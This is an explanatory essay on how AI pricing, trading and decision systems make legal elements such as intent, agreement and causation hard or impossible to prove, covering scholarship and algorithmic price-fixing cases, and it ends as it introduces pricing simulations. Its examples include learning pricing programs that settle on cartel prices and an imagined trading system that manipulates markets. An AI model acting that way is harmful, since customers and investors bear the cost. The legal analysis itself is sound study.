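# When AI makes a legal standard unprovable: intent, agreement, authorship, human decision and foreseeability

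## What has to be proved, and three ways proof can fail

Many legal rules depend on a fact about what people did or thought. Competition law forbids rival shops to agree on their prices, so a customer who sues over high prices has to show that the shops agreed. In the United States, a securities fraud claim depends on what the defendant had in mind, and copyright protects work by a human author. The maker of a dangerous product is often liable only for harm that it could have foreseen. Judges and legislators shaped these rules when people set every price, made every trade and drew every picture, and people leave evidence that a court can use. AI systems now set prices, place trades and produce text and images with little human approval of each step. When such a system acts, evidence of the required fact may be hard to find in technical records, the evidence may no longer exist, or the fact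 may never have occurred. Writing on AI and law often treats these three problems as one.

### Elements, burdens and states of mind

Lawyers call a fact of this sort an *element*, meaning something a party has to prove before the rule applies. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025), a standard instruction for criminal juries, the prosecution must prove both that the defendant did the act and that the defendant had a particular state of mind while doing it. If the prosecution fails to prove either one, the charge fails, however strong the evidence on the other.

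The *burden of proof* is the duty to prove an element, and the party that bears it loses if the proof fails. It normally rests on whoever is asking the court for something. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that default in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 case about whether a disabled child's school plan was good enough, and put the burden on the side seeking relief, whether the family or the school district. The Court added that the whole burden is very rarely placed on the party not seeking relief from the start.

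The amount of proof required varies. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In an ordinary American civil case, the party with the burden has to show only that the fact is more likely than not, a standard lawyers call preponderance of the evidence. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, defended this default on the ground that the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion." The risk is only roughly equal because a judge who finds the evidence exactly balanced must rule against the party with the burden. That small disadvantage decides the whole case if there is no evidence either way.

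Intent is hard to prove even when the actor is a person. Under the New Jersey Courts' *State of Mind* (1993), judges tell jurors that conditions of the mind such as purpose and knowledge "cannot be seen" and can be found only by inference from words and conduct. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Intent* (2009) allows jurors to infer that people ordinarily intend the natural and probable consequences of what they deliberately do, unless other evidence convinces the jurors otherwise.

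These inferences rest mostly on what people said and wrote. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) lists e-mails, letters, memos, recorded calls and testimony under cross-examination, along with revealing behaviour afterwards, such as an attempt to frighten a witness. In one of its examples, which involves software, a jury convicted the commodities trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price while planning to cancel them. His programs placed and withdrew those orders within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to decide on each one. The conviction nevertheless rested on testimony from the programmer, Jeremiah Park, that Coscia had asked him for programs that would act "[l]ike a decoy."

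### Written rules and learned rules

Park could explain Coscia's software because he had written its rules. Bathaee uses two imaginary university admissions programs to show what changes when nobody writes the rules. In the first, a programmer has written the formula. The program multiplies the applicant's test score by 10 and grade average by 6, adjusts for the difficulty of the high school, ranks the results and admits the top tenth. The second program receives the same three facts about each applicant, along with the university's past decisions, and derives its own way of sorting applicants from the pattern in those decisions.

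"Finding its own way" is less mysterious than it sounds. Suppose a program has to predict how fast someone runs a mile from height, weight and age. It starts from a formula with three unknown weights:

Predicted mile time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

It then works through hundreds or thousands of real runners, adjusting A, B and C until the gap between predicted and actual times is as small as it can make it. A person chose the three inputs and the method of adjustment, but not the values of A, B and C. With only three weights, an outsider can still see how much each input counts. A deep neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has many layers of simple computing units joined by weighted connections, and no single unit holds a separate part of the decision. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) borrows a description from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company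 Anthropic, that developers grow such systems more than they build them. A court therefore has no equivalent of Jeremiah Park to explain a trained system's behaviour. Its developers can testify about the goal, the data and the training method, but they may know no more than the judge about why the system did one particular thing.

### Every record and every witness

One test for distinguishing the ways proof can fail is whether the claimant could prove the element if given every record anyone kept, truthful testimony from every surviving witness, and enough money for experts to study all of it.

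A *difficult element* is one that full disclosure would settle. The fact exists and so does evidence of it, but the evidence is hidden, costly to obtain or technical. With an *unprovable element*, the question stays open even after full disclosure, because the fact may exist but no available record or witness could show whether it does. With an *absent element*, full disclosure defeats the claim by showing that the fact never occurred, because nobody agreed, or intended, or wrote.

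Suppose two shops on one street sell the same kettle. Within a week, both raise the price from £30 to £40 and keep it there. A customer sues, alleging that the owners agreed to fix the price.

In one version of the story, the owners made the agreement by e-mail, from private accounts they never mentioned to their lawyers. The agreement is then a difficult element, because the customer may lose for lack of money or a lucky search, even though the e-mail exists and anyone who read it would know the owners had agreed.

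Now suppose the owners left pricing to two managers who have since died, and the managers used a messaging service that deleted their messages. The service's records show that they exchanged eleven messages on the night before the increase. They might have been fixing the price of kettles or discussing something unrelated. No surviving evidence shows which, so the agreement is unprovable even if the managers did agree.

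In the last version, each owner has bought a pricing program, told it to earn as much as possible, and never communicated with the other owner. Each program tried out prices, recorded the profits, and found that whenever it cut its price, the other shop's price followed within the hour and the cut earned nothing. Both programs settled at £40 and stopped cutting. (Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by reacting to one another without any agreement.) Every log survives, the owners answer every question honestly, and the customer's experts can reconstruct the price history hour by hour. The customer loses because that history contains no agreement between the owners, and better evidence only makes the loss more certain.

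A missing element is not a problem in itself. If the kettle factory had raised its wholesale price by £10, both shops would also have moved to £40 without agreeing, and the customer should lose the case. The pricing programs are troubling because the customer pays what a cartel would have charged. Whether that is a gap in the law depends on why the law requires an agreement, which can't be learned from the records.

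The labels can also change over time. Deleting an e-mail can turn a difficult element into an unprovable one, while a rule requiring shops to keep their messages can make an otherwise unprovable element merely difficult. If an element is absent, record-keeping rules can only make its absence plainer.

### Bathaee's diagnosis

Bathaee's 2018 article is the first full statement of the problem. He wrote that he knew of no earlier detailed treatment, and later authors still define their positions in relation to his.

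He argues that tests of intent and causation depend on findings about what someone planned, knew or could foresee, which courts make by questioning people, reading what they wrote, and applying rules of thumb about how humans behave. But a system that learns from data may reach its results in ways that even its creator cannot follow. Sometimes the cause is complexity, as when a neural network spreads a decision over thousands of units, and sometimes it is what he calls dimensionality. A program that separates two groups of people by height and weight draws a line on a chart. With a third variable the line becomes a plane, and with a thousand variables no human can picture the boundary.

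He next argues that the machine has no intent of its own, so a court must look for the intent of whoever designed or used it. But because designers and users may be unable to foresee what the system will do, its conduct is weak evidence of what they intended. Bathaee concludes that intent tests "become impossible to satisfy" and that the laws relying on them stop working. He thinks the damage is worst in criminal, securities and antitrust law, where proof of intent can lead to the heaviest penalties.

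How far the conclusion holds depends on how opaque the system is. Bathaee calls a system a *strong black box* if nobody can discover, even by experimenting on it afterwards, how it reached a decision, which information determined the result, or how its inputs rank in importance. A *weak black box* is also opaque, but an expert who probes it can obtain a loose ranking of its inputs. He concedes that both are idealisations and that real systems may fall somewhere between. The ranking also has limits, because an input that ranks fourth overall may decide one case and have no effect on the next, depending on what other inputs are present.

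Bathaee sorts the intent tests into three groups by what they require. The test of every record and every witness gives different answers for different groups when applied to his examples.

**Effect intent** is the intent to bring about an unlawful result. Bathaee imagines a trading system that has access to share prices, business news and a Twitter account, and is instructed only to make a profit. It begins to place and withdraw orders at speed and to repost news stories around the time of its trades. One of the shares it trades most crashes within seconds, the system profits, and investors sue for market manipulation. The designer replies that he planned neither the cancelled orders nor the reposts, and that the reposts astonished him. If he is telling the truth, he lacked the intent. The network's opacity hardly matters to that result, because even if an expert could read the whole system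 afterwards and find the strategy it had adopted, that would not change what the designer had intended.

**Basis intent** concerns a person's reasons or justification for an act. Bathaee's bank uses an AI system to value the houses behind a bundle of mortgages, and publishes the valuations to investors as its opinion. Under American securities law, an honest opinion is not actionable merely because it turns out to be wrong, but the bank may be liable if it omits facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. An investor alleges that the system ignored floor area. The bank answers that floor area was among the data the system received. If the system is a strong black box, no one can find out whether it gave floor area any weight, so the element is unprovable in the strict sense.

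A companion example from antitrust law is less clear-cut. A dominant software company lets an AI system remove features that slow its product down, and the system removes one that a competitor depends on. Bathaee holds that no examination of the system could verify whether the feature was removed to improve performance or to harm the competitor. That seems right about the system, but the company's managers might have chosen it because they expected it to remove that feature. If one of them said so in an e-mail, intent would be difficult to prove but not unprovable. Bathaee acknowledges this possibility but still relies on the system's opacity, though searching the managers' correspondence would be more useful.

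**Gatekeeping intent** is intent that a claimant must show to bring a certain kind of claim. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than others; the challenger must also show that the government meant to discriminate. Bathaee imagines a judge who relies on an AI system trained on past sentences that carry a racial bias, which the system reproduces through the defendant's postcode. The judge intends no discrimination and the system cannot, so the element is again absent. Courts often dismiss such cases before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over its evidence, so no expert examines the system. An element that is only difficult to prove then becomes impossible to prove, because the claimant needs the evidence to reach the stage where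 they could request it.

Bathaee divides causation tests into two kinds. *Conduct-regulating* tests limit liability to results that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so that people have a reason to take precautions. Bathaee objects that if the creator of a system cannot foresee what it will do, no reasonable person can either, and the limit becomes arbitrary. *Conduct-nexus* tests require a link between the wrong and the harm. A defrauded investor must have relied on the lie, and anyone who sues in an American federal court must have an injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant. Bathaee gives the example of a government agency that uses an opaque system to allocate oil-drilling rights. A neighbour whose land suffers would have to trace the damage to the agency's decision at the outset of the lawsuit, before any expert had seen the system.

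So the article uses "impossible to satisfy" both when the truth can't be discovered and when it can be discovered but clears the defendant. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale that relaxes these tests as human supervision and transparency decline, and rejects both general transparency standards and blanket strict liability. The difference between the two situations matters for the remedy because transparency would have been relevant to the bank's valuations but would not have helped the investors who sued the surprised trader.

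In 2018, Bathaee assumed a system that could not communicate its reasons. Many current models now write out text as they work towards an answer. This text, called a *reasoning trace*, may or may not reflect what drives the answer, so it complicates his category of the strong black box but does not eliminate it.

### Was intent ever a fact about minds?

Gervais and Nay dispute the premise about evidence. In their view, courts have always inferred, imputed or constructed intent according to the purpose of each rule, rather than simply reporting someone's inner state. Their leading example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case about a man who signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer, whatever he privately meant. American statutes on electronic contracts go further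 and recognise agreements that software concludes without a person reviewing them at the time. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although corporations have no minds.

For contract law this is a strong answer, and it considerably narrows Bathaee's claim, because a learned system need not make a rule unworkable if the rule looks only to outward conduct. But inferring intent is different from imputing it. A jury that infers intent from an e-mail is finding a fact that already existed, whereas a court that imputes an employee's intent to a company is assigning the fact by rule, which lawyers call *attribution*. Inference can establish an element that is difficult to prove, but not one that is absent. For the pricing programs or the surprised trader, then, only attribution would help, and whether to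 extend it is a policy choice. Gervais and Nay accept the factual point, since they write of settings in which no individual could plausibly have intended the precise act. Some rules also remain subjective. Bathaee quotes a federal court for which the definition of market manipulation "focuses entirely on the intent of the trader."

### The reply from distributed causation

A different reply accepts that intent and causation matter but disputes that the machine is "autonomous" and causes harm by itself. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that harm comes through applications that people design, train, sell and use. The computations follow mathematical rules and give the same output whenever the input and all other conditions are the same. If a self-driving car leaves the road, one can say why. It applied its parameters to its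 current input, and those parameters resulted from the model its makers chose, the data they trained it on and the details of the learning method. Human control therefore remains, but it is dispersed among many people, none of whom did the whole thing.

Courts applying tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, have dealt with injuries that have several contributing causes before. Kim's comparison is a brick that falls on a pedestrian, where gravity, an engineer's mistake, the pedestrian's choice of route and perhaps a person who dislodged the brick may all have contributed. Some courts hold a defendant liable for the entire loss if the probability that the defendant caused it exceeds 50 per cent. Others make each defendant pay in proportion to that probability. Under enterprise liability, the victim need not show which part of a business failed, provided that the business's activity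 as a whole was flawed. For an application that becomes less accurate with use, Kim thinks experts could estimate the probability of each possible cause if the developers documented how the system was trained and operated and the victim can see the documents.

Kim in effect treats causation as difficult rather than impossible to prove, which is persuasive for a medical device or a car. The proviso about documents matters, though, because without them causation is again unprovable, as Bathaee argues. A deterministic calculation would come out the same way twice, but that does not mean anyone knew the result beforehand, and Kim leaves open what reasonable foreseeability should mean for AI. The argument also relies on the observation that most applications serve one specific task. That was fair in 2023 but fits poorly with the systems Gervais and Nay have in mind, which negotiate, plan and adapt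 to obstacles.

The larger limit is that Kim writes about tort. In the example of the two pricing programs, every link in the causal chain is human and documented, from the engineers who wrote the learning method to the owners who bought it and set it to maximise profit. One could apportion the £10 increase exactly among them, but their contributions to the price would not amount to an agreement about it, because two parties either agreed or did not. Distributed causation is a good answer to the causation half of Bathaee's argument, but it does not answer the half about intent.

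Computer scientists build large systems by treating each component as a box, defined only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) argue in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* that whoever draws the box's edges takes a position on who should answer for what, and that courts adopt this position without noticing when they accept the box as they find it. One example they discuss is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a proprietary risk score at sentencing but not to let it settle the sentence. The court showed no interest in how the company had built the tool. The obstacle there was a trade secret, which a judge can often overcome by ordering disclosure under seal. Judges already examine engineering choices in product liability and in some copyright cases, and Selbst and colleagues see no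 reason why they could not do so in a negligence or discrimination suit. Where they are right, an element that looked unprovable was only difficult to prove, and no one had sought the evidence.

### Who loses when the proof fails

In most of Bathaee's examples, the user of the AI system escapes liability because the other side carries the burden of proof. His article also contains a case that goes against the user, who carries the burden instead. A large investor uses an AI system to choose shares and buys those of a company that has lied about a research project that barely exists. When the investor sues, it must prove that it relied on the lie, which now means proving that the system took the lie into account.

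All three kinds of failure can occur in this case. If the investor kept a copy of the system as it stood on the day of the purchase, and the system is open to probing, an expert can change the research figures and see whether the decision changes. Reliance is then difficult and expensive to prove. If the investor kept no copy, or the system is a strong black box, reliance is unprovable and the defendant keeps the money despite having lied. If the expert finds that the system gave the research figures no weight, reliance is absent, because the investor would have bought the shares anyway. Bathaee notes in a footnote that shifting the burden of proof only moves the difficulty to the defendant, since the company would then have to disprove reliance by a system that it knows even less about.

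Some statutes put the burden of proof on the defendant from the beginning. In *E.M.D. Sales*, sales representatives sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime, and the company had to prove that they came under an exemption for outside salesmen, whose main work is making sales away from the employer's premises. The trial judge found that the representatives mostly carried out sales already made, and ordered the company to pay. The Supreme Court lowered the standard of proof from clear and convincing evidence to the ordinary one and sent the case back, but left the burden with the employer. Suppose a distributor's AI system closes some orders and its staff close the rest, and nobody logs which are which. The missing record would protect a defendant in a price-fixing case, but here the company could not show that selling was its staff's main work, and it would owe the overtime.

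The employees in *E.M.D. Sales* argued that the employer should face a higher standard because it controlled much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, noting that employers also control most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. A claimant who lacks access to an opponent's AI system should not expect the standard of proof to change for that reason alone.

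When an element is unprovable, the evidence cannot decide the case, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The burden hardly matters when the element is absent. If the two kettle sellers had to prove that they never agreed, for example, they would produce their programs' logs and win.

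## Agreement between competitors when software sets the price

Under American law the kettle sellers would win because competition law punishes rivals for agreeing on prices, and a high price alone is no offence. The rule comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890 and which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read the three nouns together and require some form of agreement between separate parties. The Third Circuit, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling on hotel prices in Atlantic City, repeated the usual descriptions of an agreement, among them a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme." (The Third Circuit is the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.)

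Under the rule of reason, most agreements between businesses are lawful unless a court finds that they harm competition more than they help it. But price-fixing among competitors is unlawful *per se*, so once a claimant proves the rivals agreed, they cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. The Justice Department also prosecutes price-fixing as a crime.

### Why rivals may follow each other's prices

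A few sellers can reach the price a cartel would charge without agreeing on anything. Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, borrows an example from the law professor Donald Turner. In a market with a hundred equal sellers, one that cuts its price and doubles its sales takes about one per cent of each rival's business, and nobody reacts. In a market with three, the same cut takes half of each rival's business, and both will cut their own prices. Each seller can foresee this, so none of them cuts. Prices can also rise without an agreement, as Ogilvie-Thompson explains in *Slaying the Pricing Hydra*. One seller raises its price and keeps the increase only if the others follow.

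Customers sued four of the nine petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, over prices that averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The court found no evidence of an agreement and thought the pricing pattern unsurprising because every station could read the others' signs. The stations' lawyers asked whether their clients were supposed to stop posting prices, and the court agreed that they obviously were not.

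That exchange reflects the difficulty of finding a remedy. A judge could stop the stations from responding to one another only by hiding the prices from drivers too, or by setting the price of petrol in court. Proof is also difficult, because prices often move together for innocent reasons, as they would if the kettle factory charged more. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors all refused to let a suburban cinema show new releases. Each had its own reason to refuse, since downtown cinemas drew bigger crowds, and the Supreme Court held that identical conduct was not conclusive proof of a conspiracy.

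Price-fixing agreements are seldom written down, so courts accept circumstantial evidence of them. But courts require facts beyond parallel prices, called *plus factors*. The Third Circuit looks mainly for a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as private meetings and exchanged assurances. Motive and unusual conduct prove little when there are few sellers, because all of them would like high prices and a seller that expects retaliation has good reason not to cut its own, even without an agreement, so evidence of contact usually decides the case.

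Even slight contact between competitors can be enough to prove an agreement. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), the host of a private dinner for estate agents near Washington announced that he was raising his commission from six to seven per cent and did not care what the others did. Several of them followed. Nobody had promised anything, but the court found enough evidence of a conspiracy. The host could easily have kept quiet, and his announcement did not help customers because only competitors heard it.

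### Five ways for software to keep prices high

In 2015 the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described four ways pricing software could help rivals keep prices up, and most later writers have used their labels for them.

In the *messenger* scenario, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in 2015 to doing this with other sellers, in the first criminal prosecution of its kind. The agreement exists but is hard to prove, because one meeting may be enough to set the program running. The conspirators need not speak again after that, so they leave fewer emails than an ordinary cartel. If they kept no record of the meeting and no participant will talk, the agreement becomes unprovable.

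In the *hub-and-spoke* scenario, an outside firm, the hub, has a program that recommends or sets prices for several rivals, the spokes. Such schemes are older than computers. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to film distributors demanding that they make other cinemas charge more. The letter named all the recipients, so each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same proposal, and all went along. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy although the distributors had made no explicit promises to one another. Whether an agreement is hard to prove or doesn't exist depends on what the spokes knew. If they joined a common plan, there is probably evidence of it. But there is no agreement among the rivals if each bought the software for its own reasons and the vendor steered them all towards a cartel price without telling them.

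With a *predictable agent*, each firm writes its own rules for responding to the others, for example by matching any price cut within seconds. Every firm may intend to keep prices high, but that shared intention is not an agreement if the programmers never communicated with one another. There is also no agreement in the *digital eye* scenario, where learning programs like the kettle sellers' learn on their own that cutting prices is unprofitable. The owners may not even know why their prices stay high. Economists have already produced this pricing behaviour in simulated markets.

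*Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz 2026) adds a fifth scenario, which needs much less technology. Many online shops use free tools that copy a competitor's price, perhaps with a small discount. Such a tool doesn't check whether the resulting price makes sense, as two sellers of a biology book on Amazon showed. One set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.99830 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate a $50 book would pass $23 million in about 55 rounds, and the biology book did reach that price.

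A program that reliably follows competitors' prices can help a rival who wants prices to rise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, alleges that Amazon took advantage of this with a tool known as Project Nessie. According to the FTC, Nessie estimated how likely other online shops were to follow an Amazon price increase and raised the price when they were likely enough to do so. If the others followed, Amazon kept the higher price, and if they didn't, Nessie reversed the increase. The FTC says this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in additional profit.

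Nobody alleges that the other shops agreed to this, and the FTC did not bring the Nessie claim under the Sherman Act. It relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition" and can cover a company acting alone. In September 2024 the court let the claim proceed because the FTC had alleged an anticompetitive purpose. Schwartz considers a case with neither agreement nor intent, in which rivals copy Amazon's prices mechanically and everyone's prices can stay high even though Amazon meant no harm. Schwartz doubts that competition law can reach such programs without threatening useful ones, and would instead place a duty of care on the programs' users.

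### The rim

Courts have dealt most with hub-and-spoke arrangements, in which each rival has a contract with the same software vendor. A price-fixing claim also needs an agreement among the rivals, which lawyers call the rim. Without the rim, there are only ordinary supply contracts, which courts judge under the rule of reason. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, the head of the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, called the rim "the hinge" of these cases.

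The leading rulings decide only whether a complaint may go on to discovery, so the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make an agreement plausible. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* (December 2024), a federal court in Seattle found an agreement plausible and let the claim go ahead as one of per se price-fixing. Yardi had advertised its software to landlords as a way to raise rents, and the software could work as advertised only if each landlord shared confidential data. A year earlier, a court in Tennessee had taken a similar view of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to large landlords. That court gave most weight to the allegation that each landlord supplied its private figures knowing that its rivals did the same and that RealPage would use all of them to advise everyone.

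By contrast, the trial court dismissed *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a case about hotels in Las Vegas. Cendyn's program combined each hotel's own confidential data with its rivals' published prices, and the court saw nothing unreasonable in consulting public sources. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026, as MLex reported in *Plaintiffs denied US high court review of antitrust case* (2026).

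Guests of six Atlantic City casino-hotels that used Cendyn's software also lost at first. The trial judge dismissed their complaint in September 2024, noting that the hotels had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years and could override its prices, and that the guests had not alleged that it pooled the hotels' data. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Cornish-Adebiyi*.

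The appeals judges gave little weight to the dates, because the guests' complaint was about the hotels' continued use of the program from 2018 onwards. The power to override the program did not decide the matter either, because the hotels allegedly accepted the recommended price 90 per cent of the time and let only selected staff depart from it. On pooling, the court read the complaint more generously than the trial judge had. The guests alleged that every hotel knew its rivals were feeding in confidential room rates and occupancy figures, and that the rivals knew this of one another. The court reasoned that asking for more detail would require the guests to explain Cendyn's private software before they had seen it. The Third Circuit thus treated the rim, the agreement among the hotels themselves, as a difficult element, since hotel guests, unlike Cendyn's engineers, have no means of finding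 out whether the program pools data.

Another part of the reasoning is weaker. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent, which is odd for hotels that want full rooms because guests gamble. The judges said they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' confidence that nobody would undercut them. Tacit collusion could also explain it, because a hotel that expects its rivals to match a lower price by evening gains few guests by cutting. Without the allegations about shared data, the hotels would look much like the petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard.

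Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) see a potential conflict between the courts and a path to the Supreme Court because both appeals concern the same vendor (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*). The conflict may be narrower than it looks. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes *Cornish-Adebiyi* as the first appeal to directly address what a complaint about a hub-and-spoke pricing algorithm must contain (*Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*). The guests must still prove what they alleged. If the evidence shows that Cendyn's program kept each hotel's data separate and that the hotels knew it, the guests will lose their main evidence of a rim.

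### What the RealPage settlement restricts

The Justice Department settled its own lawsuit against RealPage in November 2025 through a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enforces. Glad listed the main terms:

- RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old.
- It may not report rents for any area smaller than a state.
- It must accept a monitor whom the court appoints, and follow a written compliance policy that the Department has approved.
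- It must cooperate in the government's continuing case against the landlords.

In July 2026 the property manager Willow Bridge accepted a decree that also stops landlords from exchanging sensitive pricing information directly.

Glad thinks the RealPage terms precisely match the harm, which he attributes to rivals replacing independent decisions with shared private information. Sethi thinks the terms miss the harm, because a vendor could cause it without shared data. The vendor could recommend a small increase to all its clients at once, watch each client's own sales, and repeat this until the increases stopped adding to profits. The clients would arrive at something close to the cartel price although the program never used one client's confidential figures to advise another. This is a serious objection to the settlement. It also exposes a limit in *Cornish-Adebiyi*, because a court that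 looks for the rim, the agreement among competitors, in pooled confidential data would find none here.

### Two shops with nothing in common

Glad told his audience to expect three questions when the hub is an AI model. He added that he was not announcing a theory under which the Department would bring charges.

When rivals feed private data into one model and follow its advice, Glad would first ask whether each understood that its data would shape the advice the other received. On the right evidence, that might be enough to show an agreement. He would apply the same reasoning to general-purpose AI models, since most providers train on what users type unless the user objects, and competing users may know it. He places intent with the people who chose to feed the system and follow its output, regardless of who wrote the code. In his view, the per se rule applies wherever competitors have agreed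 not to compete, whatever tool they used.

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, writing in 2026, also holds that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. In his account, a vendor that gathers sellers' figures and returns them in aggregate runs an information exchange, which is often lawful. If the vendor asks each subscriber to commit to its recommended price, and they do, it becomes the hub of a price-fixing conspiracy even if the subscribers never speak to one another. Hovenkamp thinks *Gibson* "seems quite wrong," partly because the hotels followed the program most of the time. California has since amended its own law to cover vendors who coerce others into using a recommended price.

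Now suppose the two kettle sellers bought their learning programs from different vendors and share no data. On Glad's question about the agreement, the owners could not have understood anything about each other, because they have no common model or pooled data. Each owner did decide to rely on a program, but intended only to make as much money as possible, which is lawful. Even an owner who reads the logs, and learns that the program has stopped cutting its price because the shop across the road always retaliates, knows only what the petrol station owners knew. The per se rule therefore does not apply. The result is the same under Hovenkamp's test, because the owners agreed on nothing.

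Glad is confident that software makes cartels easier to catch. Every change of settings leaves a timestamped record, and engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know how the program works. Any of them could claim a reward for reporting a crime. In January 2026 the Department paid its first such reward, $1 million, in a case of rigged bidding at online car auctions. This is a good argument for messengers and hubs, where there is an agreement to find. In the case of the two shops, those witnesses would help the defence because there was no agreement for them to report.

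A reader who commented on Hovenkamp's essay raised a harder case, in which the companies' programs communicate. One program might propose £40 in a message and the other accept. This looks like an agreement, though neither owner made it or knew of it. Hovenkamp's test would clear the owners. Glad discusses conspirators who send AI agents to coordinate for them, but in his example, people have already conspired. Whether the programs' bargain counts as their owners' depends on a rule of attribution, which his speech does not supply.

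### Can a program be the missing agreement?

Sethi believes that existing law already covers the two shops. On this view, rivals who follow each other's prices do act together, since one makes an offer by raising its price and the other accepts by matching it. Turner and Richard Posner, a judge and scholar, both accepted this, though they disagreed about whether to prohibit such pricing. The law tolerates this tacit collusion because of the problems of proof and remedy. Those problems disappear when rivals coordinate through an avoidable device that does nothing for customers, so courts can treat the result as a *tacit agreement*.

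Foley's dinner announcement was such a device. In Sethi's view, another was a database that U.S. airlines used to propose future fare increases to one another. They attached codes that rivals, but not passengers, could interpret, and postponed an increase until the others matched it. The Justice Department sued, and in 1994 the airlines accepted a decree that ended the practice.

Sethi argues that a collusive pricing program belongs in the same category because a court can both detect it and remove it. An expert can read a rule that a programmer wrote. If the program learned its behaviour instead, the expert can run a copy in a simulated market, make a rival cut its price, and see whether the program responds by charging very low prices for a while and then returning to the high one. With shared software, the test is whether subscribers' average price rises as more rivals join. A judge who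 finds collusion could order the firm to delete the rule, limit how much price history the program remembers, or retrain it with a penalty for collusive behaviour, all without setting anyone's price. Sethi would hold firms responsible for their programs as they already are for their employees.

On Sethi's theory, the logs that clear the kettle sellers would instead establish the claim against them. The claimant would no longer have to prove that the owners agreed, only that their programs reward high prices and punish low ones. This comes close to an effects test, though it is still called a test for agreement. Sethi would reply that courts have long used "agreement" as a label for coordination worth suppressing. The conviction of people who merely listened to a dinner speech and then raised their commissions lends that some support, but those people had heard a competitor say what he was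 going to do, while the shop owners heard nothing from their competitors.

Sethi answers the objection that nobody intended to collude by arguing that good motives have never excused a cartel, and cites a case in which trial lawyers acted together to raise their fees for reasons they considered altruistic. But those lawyers had plainly agreed, and only their motives were in question, so the case does not show that an agreement can exist without anyone making it.

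The tests may also be too broad. Sethi counts a rule that sets a price at 99.8 per cent of a rival's as plainly collusive, because it follows the rival's price up as well as down. But the rule also undercuts the rival every time, which customers usually want, and Schwartz doubted that competition law could safely forbid this kind of rule. Sethi's benchmark is a firm that takes the market price as given and ignores what any particular rival does. Such firms exist in markets with a hundred sellers, but Turner's example shows that no sensible seller behaves that way in a market with three, with or without a program.

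The Third Circuit's decision in *Flat Glass* (2004) is also an obstacle. The court gave two reasons for not treating tacit collusion as illegal. The first was that courts have no workable remedy, a problem Sethi's proposals address. The second was that rivals who merely respond to one another have not made an "agreement" under the Sherman Act. Even a trial judge in the Third Circuit persuaded by Sethi's arguments about testing and retraining would have to follow that second holding unless the full circuit court or the Supreme Court overturned it.

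## Experiments on pricing agents that were never told to collude

The dispute between Sethi and the *Flat Glass* court would matter little if pricing programs never behaved like the kettle sellers'. Economists can test whether they do by having programs set the prices of competing products in a simulated market. They tell each program to earn as much as it can, give the programs no way to communicate, and see where prices settle.

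### A market with two sellers

Most of the experiments share a design called a repeated Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price round after round. Each seller has one product that costs 1 to make. In every round the sellers set their prices at the same moment, and simulated customers buy from one of them or buy nothing. If seller A charges *a* and seller B charges *b*, A's share of the customers is

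e^((2 − a)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − a)/0.25) + e^((2 − b)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 0.25 for how strongly customers prefer one product over another for reasons other than price, and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. A cheaper product attracts more customers, but a slightly lower price does not attract all of them.

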